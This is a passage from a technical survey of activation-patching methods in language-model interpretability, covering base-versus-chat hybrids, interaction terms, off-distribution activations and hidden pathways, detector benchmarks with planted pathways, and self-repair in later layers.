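Zhou traced part of the interaction to individual latents. Zhou used crosscoders trained on the outputs of the last few feed-forward blocks to pick the 200 latents with the largest effect on the margin in each of three model pairs. Removing these latents' contributions reduced the interaction in those final layers by 26% to 48%, while removing randomly chosen latents did not reduce it.

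Restoring the same latents had a smaller effect. When Zhou copied their activity from a run of the chat model into the hybrid with base lower layers and chat upper layers, the margin rose by 0.49 logits, about 8% of what the hybrid was missing. The latents are therefore involved in the interaction, but copying them supplies little of what the chat model's lower layers normally provide.

Changing the feed-forward blocks in the middle of the network had much larger effects. Putting the chat model's middle blocks into the hybrid raised the margin by 1.71 logits, and putting the base model's into the chat model lowered it by 3.57. In both cases, only a small part of the effect passed through the selected latents.

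The outcome also depends on what the experimenter measures. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) decodes a provisional prediction from every layer and measures its KL divergence from the model's own final prediction. Chat models settle on their final prediction later than base models do. Giving base models the chat models' late feed-forward blocks increased the divergence in the last fifth of the layers by 0.34 nats, while the reverse swap reduced it by 0.51 nats in the chat models. But when Zhou measured the logit margin, late chat feed-forward blocks added only 0.004 logits when they received base activations. Such a swap can therefore make a base model settle later without noticeably shifting its output toward the chat model's token.

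### How well the result holds up

The first disagreement is an unusual position, so Zhou tested others. The interaction was 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements. It was only 3% as large at positions before the models diverged, where Zhou scored the tokens they would later disagree about. The interaction was also about 1.5 logits when the preceding text was a longer passage written entirely by one of the models, and which model wrote it made little difference. The effect is therefore strongest where the two models first disagree, but it isn't confined to that position.

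Another possibility is that the chat model's lower layers have already determined the token. Zhou therefore looked at cases where decoding the activation at the boundary did not yet favor the chat model's token. The interaction remained positive in these cases.

The interaction could also be an artifact of the hybrids. When Zhou moved the activations gradually from the base values to the chat values, the effect increased smoothly. Changes of the same size with their coordinates shuffled and some signs reversed produced 31% of the effect. If the real patch merely disrupted the upper layers, the shuffled changes should have done about as well, so disruption is unlikely to explain most of the interaction. These tests don't show whether the chat upper layers handle base activations normally, and Zhou doesn't claim that the hybrid runs resemble ordinary use.

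The result concerns the next token. To test whether that token matters later, Zhou forced chat models to begin with either their own preferred token or the base model's, then let them continue normally. On mathematical word problems, the chat models answered correctly about 16 percentage points more often when they began with their own token. A single token can therefore affect the final answer, but this test doesn't measure how much of a chat model's general behaviour depends on the interaction. The main experiments also used no chat template, because the two models had to process identical tokens. The interaction could be larger or smaller in a normal conversation, which does use a template.

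### Interaction terms in ordinary patching

The same formula applies to patching within a single model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that one of the two standard estimates has always included an interaction. Let M be the patched component, and let Y(rest, M) be the output when the rest of the model runs on one prompt and M takes its value from another. Denoising, which installs the clean value in the corrupted run, gives

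install = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

and noising, which removes it from the clean run, gives

remove = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

Subtracting one from the other leaves the familiar difference of differences:

remove = install + interaction

Researchers now usually measure a component's importance by removing it. The result depends partly on what the rest of the model is doing, though researchers often interpret it as only the effect that passes through that component.

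The distortion can be large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The corrupted prompts use the same sentence with different names, none repeated. For one attention head that copies the correct name to the output, installing its clean value increased the logit difference between the names by 2.575, while removing that value decreased it by only 0.294. The interaction was −2.281, because other heads also copy the name when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt. An earlier head that helps detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Installing its clean value had an effect of 0.020 and removing it had an effect of 1.082, because this head does very little unless the heads that depend on it are also processing the clean prompt.

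### Why interactions grow with the distance

Later layers read only the sum of a component's output and everything that bypasses it. Suppose these layers square the sum, and that switching from the corrupted to the clean prompt increases both contributions from 0 to 1. The four combinations of contributions then give outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 4, as in the first table of this section. The interaction of 2 comes entirely from the squaring.

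If both contributions grow to 2 instead, the outputs become 0, 4, 4 and 16, and the interaction rises to 8. For this function, it is always twice the product of the two changes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δM‖ · ‖δB‖ · C

Here δM is the change in the component's output, δB is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and C is the maximum curvature of the later computation over the range of activations involved, measured by the norm of its matrix of second derivatives. The further apart the two activations are, the larger the interaction can be.

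The interaction is zero if either change is zero, or if the effects of the two changes on the later computation add together, as they do when that computation is linear, for example. A large distance doesn't guarantee a large interaction, because the formula gives only an upper limit.

Transformers are generally far from linear in this sense. In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) removed adjacent layers separately and together, then used the same formula to find what the layers compute only when both are present. Across seven models, the average size of this joint component was 0.30 to 0.43 times that of the second layer's own update at the start of pretraining (or the earliest available checkpoint), and 0.52 to 0.80 times by the end. Subtracting it damaged predictions more than subtracting a random vector of the same size, so interaction between layers seems to be normal and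 useful in these models. But the *changes* from later training don't have to interact, as OpenMath2 shows.

### Why the obvious remedies fail

Reporting only the effect of installing a component keeps interactions out of the estimate, but it misses components that work together. In GPT-2, the head that helps detect the repeated name ranks second of 144 heads by the effect of removing it but 19th by the effect of installing it. Another head that supports the same process drops from seventh to 62nd.

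More similar prompts reduce the interaction because their activations are closer together. On a grammar task in which the two prompts differ by a single word, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that installing and removing ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.99, compared with about 0.5 for the dissimilar name prompts. However, similar prompts can also hide the mechanism of interest. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, it still contains a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition no longer stand out.

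The effect of patching a group of components together includes interactions among its members. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example in which GPT-2 has to complete a range of years with a year later than the first. Disabling one early feed-forward block lowered the score by 0.374, and disabling another lowered it by 0.517. Disabling both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. Groups of three or more can have further interactions that don't appear when components are tested in pairs.

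Testing every combination would expose all of these, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional component. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so even this small model has too many combinations to test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring interactions and treating them as information about how components relate.

### From two prompts to two models

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare prompts within one model, so applying their result to a base model and a chat model is an inference. Part of the result carries over better than the rest.

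The identity remove = install + interaction is arithmetic on four outputs, so it also holds when the chat and base models replace the clean and corrupted prompts. The rest of the model then includes everything else that chat training changed. An estimate from resetting part of a chat model therefore includes that part's interaction with all of those other changes.

The proof of the upper limit, however, assumes that the same later computation reads all four activations, which is false when chat training has also changed the layers that read them. Suppose the lower layers produce a number x and the upper layers multiply it by a weight, and both x and the weight are 1 in the base model and 2 in the chat model. The four outputs are 1, 2, 2 and 4, so the interaction is 1. Both models' upper layers are linear, but there is still an interaction because training changed both the activation and the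 weight that multiplies it. Patching between prompts does not have this source of interaction, because the weights stay the same.

The assumption holds in Minder and colleagues' experiment, where the chat model's upper layers read every hybrid activation. There, the patched latents can interact only with the part of the layer-13 difference that the patch leaves out. If the base model's upper layers read the activations instead, the latents' effect could be smaller, as Zhou's results suggest, or about the same, as with OpenMath2.

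### Reporting the effect under both models

Zhou advises anyone who traces a difference to late layers to report the effect of those layers on both models' activations. For a patch in the lower layers, the equivalent is to report its effect when each model's later layers read it. This takes little extra work, because two of the four runs are the unmodified models and a study that already has one hybrid needs only the other. Publishing all four outputs would let readers calculate the interaction and see how any stated share of the difference depends on the order of the swaps.

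A report should also state the boundary layer. Zhou placed it at about 60% of the model's depth, but in the four smaller pairs, swapping only the last three layers retained 52% of the interaction, and swapping only the last layer retained 23%.

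## Hybrid activations that neither model produces

Testing a patch with each model's reading layers shows how much its effect depends on those layers, but not whether they process the patched activation as they usually would. A hybrid run may produce chat behaviour through a computation that neither model performs on ordinary text.

An activation is off-distribution if it is unlike any that the receiving model produces on ordinary inputs. How patching can create one depends on what the experimenter copies.

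A whole activation copied from the chat model into the base model comes from an ordinary run of the chat model, but it may still be unlike the inputs the base layers normally receive. For example, chat activations in Gemma 2 2B are larger than base ones, and this may also be why some of Laubrock's stitched models scored outside the range of their two parent models.

Adding chat latents to a base activation may produce an activation that is unnatural for both models, since neither computed the sum. In the chat model, a refusal latent might always occur with other changes that the dictionary did not capture. The hybrid would then contain the latent without those changes.

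When the experimenter replaces activations at only some positions, each copied vector is one the donor model produced, but neither model would produce the resulting sequence on its own. In Minder and colleagues' template patch, for example, later positions attend to a mixture of chat and base activations. Loos and Eberle's cache swaps create similar mixtures when they cover only part of the text.

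### How two ordinary activations make an unusual one

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric argument. Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is √2 (about 1.41) from the centre.

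If both points are drawn at random from the disc, the mixture lands outside it about 9% of the time. For any region, some pairs must produce a mixture outside it unless the region contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes have this property. Correlated coordinates rule it out. For example, a height of two metres and a child's shoe size are each ordinary, but they rarely occur in the same person.

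The proof concerns activations from one region in one model. The activations of a base model and a chat model may occupy different regions, so the proof gives even less assurance about patching between them. Copying a whole activation within one model always gives a natural vector, but copying one between models can give a vector that is unnatural for the receiving model.

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move activations in practice:

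- adding the average difference between two conditions to an activation
- replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it
- exchanging a learned subspace between two prompts.

Grant and colleagues compared each set of altered activations with natural ones, using a distance between distributions. All three sets were further from natural activations than natural activations were from one another. The autoencoder result matters for Minder and colleagues' hybrids because the All and Error conditions both contain dictionary reconstructions. Grant and colleagues stress that the distances alone don't invalidate the methods or their findings.

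### Differences that the later layers ignore

An activation can be far from anything natural without affecting the output. If the next computation multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and v is a vector for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

The vectors that W turns into zero form its null-space. Grant and colleagues extend this idea from a matrix to any later computation ψ, such as all the remaining layers. For a set X of activations, the behavioural null-space is

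N(ψ, X) = { v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X }

Adding a vector from this set to any activation in X does not change the output. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless to claims about what ψ does as a whole.

Such an activation may still undermine claims about the steps inside ψ. Suppose the chat model's reading layers respond only to whether an activation is positive along a refusal direction. In ordinary runs its value there lies between −5 and 5, and a patch sets it to 9. The chat model refuses exactly as it would at 5, so the patch supports the claim that the sign along this direction controls refusal. But some neuron in the next layer may respond more strongly to 9 than it ever does in ordinary runs, so its activity in the patched run would be a misleading guide to what it ordinarily does.

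### Patches that open a hidden pathway

Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations but affects the output after a patch. They construct a small network that takes four numbers (a, b, c, d) and feeds them to three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

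unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units is positive. The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). To turn a class B activation into a class A one, the experimenter adds the class A average minus the class B average, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
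|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: either activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but in one the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is zero for every natural activation. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the patch showed how the network recognises class A.

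The other patched activation is also unnatural, since d is 0 throughout class A, but it works through unit 1, which class A does use. So an activation can be off-distribution without opening a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched activation to the nearest point between the natural class-A activations to see whether the effect survives. In this network, both patched activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the sum is 0, so the check removes both successes and doesn't show which one depended on unit 3.

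A hidden pathway can also stay unnoticed until the context changes. An extended version of the network takes an extra number from the context, which can make it output a third class, C. The patched network still outputs A when this number is below 0.75, but outputs C when it is between 0.75 and 1. The unpatched network never outputs C in that range. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. By analogy, a patch that makes a base model refuse harmful requests in English might do something else in Hindi or in a long conversation. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched activations depart from natural ones and testing the patch in varied contexts.

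### The harm depends on the claim

Suppose adding a direction to the base model makes it refuse harmful requests, but only through neurons that are silent in ordinary runs of both models. The patch still shows that adding the direction is enough to make that base model refuse, which may satisfy a developer who only wants to control the model's behavior. But it doesn't support the claim that the chat model refuses in this way, because the chat model doesn't use those neurons in ordinary runs.

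Grant and colleagues therefore argue that no complete list of harmless departures can hold for every claim. An experimenter may even choose an off-distribution activation on purpose, for example to check that a direction has no effect on later layers. So closing a high fraction of the KL gap can be good evidence for one claim and no evidence for another.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Two years earlier, researchers had disagreed about a related case. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined patches along a single direction. If a is an activation and v is a vector of length 1, such a patch gives

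patched activation = a + (p′ − p) · v

where p is how far a lies along v, and p′ is the corresponding number for the activation from another prompt. The patch can change the output only if the two prompts differ along v and the later computation responds to movement along v.

Makelov and colleagues showed that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. The prompts differ along a disconnected direction, but that difference does not affect the later layers. A change along a dormant direction would affect the later layers, but the prompts hardly differ there. If v combines the two, patching along v moves the activation along the dormant direction because the prompts differ along the disconnected one.

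Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It turns x into the three numbers (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second plus the third. The first number is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output. Suppose the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5. Patching the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the sum of the first two directions gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 · 2 + 1, which is also 5. But the second number is now 2, and it is 0 on every real input.

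They found something similar in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the output a hypothesis predicts. Their hypothesis was that the direction encodes which of the two names came first. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means that the preference is gone on average.

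| What the patch replaces | In a layer-8 feed-forward block | In the residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects, but in the feed-forward block, removing the part that cannot influence the output eliminates most of the effect. Replacing the block's whole activation slightly increases the model's confidence in the correct name. Earlier research had also found no significant role for this block in the task. Makelov and colleagues therefore called the apparent discovery an interpretability illusion. They expect such directions to exist in most feed-forward blocks that lie between two components exchanging information. They found one even after replacing the block's weights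 with random numbers.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They mainly argue that directions that everyone accepts also fail the test in the middle row of the table. In the copying network, everyone accepts that the third number carries the signal. The output weights respond only to the part (0, 0.4, 0.2) of its direction. Patching along this part alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8, only 20% of the way to 5, so the accepted direction would count as an illusion under this test.

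This is because real inputs move activations only within a limited region, and that movement can easily include directions that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues see no reason why a faithful representation should avoid these directions. They would consider a confirmed case a discovery about the network's latent causal structure.

Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. Patching the direction in the feed-forward block changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model solves 91.6% of the examples. They take this low rate as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that shifts the logits by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. In a second experiment, on changing which fact a model recalls, Makelov and colleagues trained each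 direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction will fit that pair and probably no others.

The positions have since moved closer. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which kept its title. The conference version adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

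Wu and colleagues' algebra is correct, so removing the disconnected part is not a sufficient test for an illusion. But the case against the feed-forward block also rests on the results from the whole-activation patch and the random weights. Makelov and colleagues concede that the block might contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel, and that a patch along one direction separates them, but they consider this unlikely. Even if it were true, the cancelling signals would explain what GPT-2 can be made to do but little about how it ordinarily finds the name.

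### Dormant directions between two models

To avoid the problem, Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream, which is a bottleneck because no information from lower layers at that position can bypass it. In the conference version, they argue that a direction there can't be dormant and still affect the output.

This advice gives less protection when the lower and upper layers come from different models. Chat training may have taught the lower layers to write along a direction that the base model's lower layers never use. A patch from the chat model would then activate a direction that is dormant in the base model, and the base model's upper layers may respond to it because nothing in training taught them to ignore it.

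Chat-only latents are likely candidates for such directions, because researchers select them for being nearly absent from base activations. Minder and colleagues pass them to the chat model's upper layers, which also receive them in ordinary runs. If the base model's upper layers received them instead, dormant pathways would be most worrying for the latents that best pass the tests for being specific to the chat model.

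### Planting pathways to test the detectors

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which patches succeed through a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such pathways into four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

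Each modified model had 24 planted units in a layer above the patch. A unit became active only if the input to its layer went further in some direction than it did on any benchmark prompt, so the units stayed inactive on those prompts and left the model's answers unchanged. When a patch produced the intended answer, Liu and Chen switched the planted units off. If the answer changed back, they counted the patch as a wrong-mechanism success.

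In some models, the planted units wrote directly to the output. In others, they drove either one or 64 existing neurons beyond their usual range. The hardest version spread the effect over 128 neurons and kept each within its natural range, so only the combination was unusual. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, some with no planted pathway.

The obvious way to find suspicious patches is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen also developed a clamping test, which examines what happens in the layers above:

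1. For each feed-forward neuron above the patch, record its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
2. Repeat the patched run, but hold every neuron within its range, one layer after another.
3. Measure how much of the answer's logit margin disappears:

score = (margin in patched run − margin with clamping) / typical margin in ordinary runs

A score above 1 means unusual neuron activity supplied more than a typical natural margin. If the margin doesn't fall, the score is 0. A variant first moves each layer's activity toward a pattern typical of similar ordinary runs and then clamps it, so the score can also reflect unusual combinations of activity.

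The table gives each method's AUROC on successful patches. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, and guessing gives 0.5. The ranges cover both tasks and all four models.

| Method | Pathway visible in single neurons | Pathway hidden in combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
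| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving toward typical patterns, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the pronoun task, distance from natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing, because patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that the pathways let small, typical-looking changes alter the answer, while the model's own mechanism often needs larger ones. So a patch can be close to natural activations without working through the model's own mechanism.

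Grant and colleagues had proposed a better check, which adds the unnatural part of a patched activation to natural activations and measures whether the output changes. In this benchmark, the check's AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, which is too inconsistent to rely on.

The clamping test did much better when the pathway was visible in single neurons than when it was hidden in combinations of them. Part of this success follows from the test's setup, because clamping a planted unit that is always silent in ordinary runs switches it off, and Liu and Chen did almost the same thing to decide which successes were genuine. They therefore treat the single-neuron cases as a sanity check and the hidden combinations as the informative test. On hidden combinations, clamping was often near chance, and the variant improved results on some models but not others. No method was reliable for hidden combinations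 in Qwen's pronoun task.

### Searches that find the wrong pathway

Training a direction to produce a particular output favors hidden pathways, because training rewards the output however it arises. In the pronoun task, when the planted pathways were visible in single neurons, they supplied most of the margin in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. On the "is" or "are" task, the share was 0.2% to 7% in GPT-2 and 47% to 76% in Qwen.

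Training can also discourage this. On GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalised directions that caused unusual activity in later layers. In the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied mainly on these pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty failed when they also barred the search from the directions that carried the genuine signal, and 92–100% of the remaining successes still relied mainly on the planted pathways.

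Grant and colleagues had used a related penalty, which pulls patched activations toward the average of natural activations that should represent the same thing. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced patched activations' distance from natural ones without lowering DAS's accuracy. In a small artificial task, directions trained with the penalty also transferred better to new classes. But Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and the benchmark results support this warning.

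Dictionary latents may be less prone to this problem than DAS directions, because researchers train crosscoders to reconstruct activations rather than to change the output. However, choosing latents by how much of the KL gap they close reintroduces some selection for changing the output.

### What happened in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a detector can find but not how often such pathways exist naturally, so Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to unmodified models. When they copied whole activations, added average differences or used ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes scored above 1 in any model and task.

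They then ran a restricted form of DAS that excluded the direction ordinary DAS had found and one or more of the directions along which activations vary most. With one high-variance direction excluded, it succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of these successes scored above 1. Pythia's genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions, so these successes didn't require a hidden pathway.

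In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task scored above 1 with one direction excluded, and 47 of 155 did with four excluded, both about 30%. The share was 12% to 14% on the pronoun task and zero on the task with the repeated name. All these cases came from patches at the final token, which pushed normally active neurons beyond their usual range.

Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without a planted pathway to switch off, they can't confirm that the answers came from a mechanism Qwen doesn't normally use. Later layers may also react to the clamping itself. In the modified models, the same threshold flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway was visible in single neurons, but at most 2.6% when it was hidden in combinations of neurons. The near-absence of cases in GPT-2 and Pythia is therefore good evidence against pathways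 visible in single neurons, but almost no evidence against hidden ones.

### Whose natural range counts?

All these experiments patch within one model. Liu and Chen ran a small comparison of Qwen2.5-1.5B with its instruction-tuned version and found that, without planted pathways, 0 of 591 and 1 of 599 successes were above the threshold. But they tested each model separately and copied nothing between them.

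A neuron's natural range of activity for a given answer can differ between a base model and its chat model. Suppose a neuron's activity stays between 0 and 1 when the base model refuses and between 0 and 4 when the chat model does. A patch from the chat model into the base model produces a refusal and raises the neuron's activity to 3. That is unnatural for the base model, and clamping the activity to 1 may remove the refusal. But 3 is within the chat model's range, as expected if the patch has reproduced the chat model's computation. An activity of 7 would be suspicious because it is outside both ranges.

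The appropriate range therefore depends on what the experimenter wants to claim:

| Claim | Reading layers | Natural range |
|---|---|---|
| The patch restores the chat model's usual computation | Chat | Chat model |
| The patch switches on an ability the base model already has | Base | Base model |
| The patch makes the base layers compute as the chat layers do | Base | Chat model |

The claim in the top row fits the hybrid runs of Minder and colleagues. It is the easiest to test because the experimenter can record the ranges in ordinary chat runs. The claim in the bottom row requires more caution because chat training changed the neuron's weights, so the same level of activity may have a different effect in each model.

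For the middle row, the base model has to produce the behaviour often enough to establish a range. If it almost never refuses, there are too few natural refusals for comparison. The experimenter could elicit some by placing examples of refusals before the request or by starting the reply in a chat style, but either method would alter the neurons' activity.

Clamping can also add chat behaviour by accident. If a neuron's activity always lies between 2 and 4 when the chat model refuses, clamping it to that range raises it to 2 when it would otherwise be inactive. This may push the output toward refusal and mask the loss of a hidden pathway. A suitable control would apply the same clamping without the patch and check whether the output changes. The control also matters in the Gemma experiments because the unpatched baseline there is a hybrid run and may already cause unusual activity.

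The test would need further changes before it could be reported alongside a KL fraction. It compares runs that give the same answer to a two-way choice, whereas the KL covers the whole vocabulary at many positions. One could begin with a choice that matters, such as the first word of a refusal against the first word of an answer. The test also clamps only feed-forward neurons at the final position. In a run that mixes positions from both models, a hidden pathway could pass through attention to earlier positions, so the test would also have to cover attention.

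An advantage of using two models is that both can process the same text, so every hybrid run has an exact counterpart in an ordinary run of the chat model. Comparing the two runs neuron by neuron can reveal activity that appears only in the hybrid. To test how well this works, one could give the reading layers extra units that are inactive in ordinary runs of both models, patch between the models, and check which successful patches stop working when those units are switched off.

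## Later layers that compensate for a patch

When resetting part of a chat model barely changes its output, the part may have done little, or later layers may have compensated for the loss. Later layers can also counteract a signal that a patch adds. Either kind of compensation makes the output change less than the patched component alone would have changed it.

### Direct effect, total effect and compensation

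Suppose an attention head adds 2.0 to the logit of "Sorry", the first word of a refusal. An experimenter removes the head's output, holds every other component's output at its unpatched value, and sees the logit fall by 2.0. This is the head's direct effect. In an ordinary patched run, the later layers recompute their outputs from the altered activation. If the new outputs raise the logit by 1.4, it falls by only 0.6, which is the total effect. The compensation is the difference between the two changes:

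compensation = total change − direct change = −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4

Patching experiments normally measure the total effect. Here, that correctly measures how much removing the head changes the output, but it understates the head's direct contribution to the refusal by 70%.

The direct effect can also mislead, because it covers only what travels straight to the output along the residual stream. It leaves out anything that a later layer has to process first, so a head in an early layer can be essential and still have no direct effect.

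### The Hydra effect and self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of effect in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer's attention or feed-forward block with its outputs on 15 other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of the later blocks changed.

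In one experiment, removing the attention block in layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Feed-forward blocks near the end of the network, which normally lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues also describe two simple circuits in which removing a component does not change the output. In one, a second component takes over when the first is missing. In the other, the second component always cancels the first, so the first has no net effect. An experimenter who measures only the total effect cannot tell the two circuits apart, although only the first circuit has a backup.

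Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models processing ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They found compensation in several model families, mostly when the removed head was in a later layer. The compensation was usually partial, and for any one head it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the model did better without the head. They doubted that such a noisy process had a single explanation, and identified two mechanisms.

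The first is the final normalisation, which divides the last activation by its size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the activation makes the activation smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · direct change

S is the activation's size before the removal and S′ is its size afterwards. Suppose the logit is 20, the direct change is −2.0 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.40 − 2.04, or −1.64, so the 2% difference in size offsets 0.36 of the 2.0-logit drop without any layer reacting to the removal. On the tokens where heads had their largest direct effects, normalisation offset around 30% of those effects on average, which Rushing and Nanda treat as a rough estimate.

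The second mechanism, anti-erasure, involves a few feed-forward neurons. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the net contribution is 0.3x. When the head is removed, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last block made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that responded varied with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

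### How large a change does an ablation make?

Anti-erasure suggests that some apparent repair isn't a reaction to damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) generalizes this idea, arguing that the components that seem to compensate already oppose the removed signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength. Ablation weakens the signal, so the opposition weakens too.

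Testing this requires more than one size of intervention. Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The experimenters set the core to a series of values and expressed each as a dose:

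dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value they imposed, m is the midpoint between the core's ordinary values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the statement in question. A dose of +1 leaves the core unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the core the value it ordinarily has on the partner statement.

On this scale, deleting a neuron can give an extreme dose. Suppose its value is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −3 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and +3 on the false statement, which strengthens the signal for "false". Taking the value from a random prompt, a common alternative, is no better controlled. If half the prompts are true and half are false, the replacement either changes almost nothing or reverses the signal. Some of the noise in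 earlier studies may therefore come from uncontrolled doses.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much every later unit (a neuron or another direction in the weights) helped the correct verdict. A backup that switches on after a loss should contribute a constant amount until the signal has fallen far enough, and then rise. They found something closer to a straight line:

contribution = own part + γ · dose

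A unit with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, which opposes the core more strongly as the core's signal grows, while a unit with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on. Of the 81 units that could read the core's output, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In ordinary runs on true statements, one neuron in Gemma 2 9B lowered the margin for the correct verdict by 1.42 logits. When the core's value was replaced with its partner's, the same neuron raised the margin by 0.47 logits. A researcher who saw only these two results would probably call the neuron a backup.

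The experimenters fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. At those new doses, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is gradual but weaker evidence that it is linear, because curves through the same points predicted the responses at the new doses better. The response levelled off beyond a dose of −1.

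Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 small's name-completion task, where earlier researchers had identified backup heads. Seven of the ten heads above the core followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the backup heads differently and found that three of the four that most resemble the main heads contributed about as much with the main heads removed as with them present. The largest increases in contribution they report were in two other backup heads, which also had the steepest slopes among the backups in Ahmad and colleagues' results. With the main heads removed, one of these two went from lowering the margin by 0.36 logits to raising it by 0.24.

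Ahmad and colleagues also checked normalisation and found that it explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they examined. This is consistent with the 30% above, because their intervention replaces a signal with its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shrink the activation.

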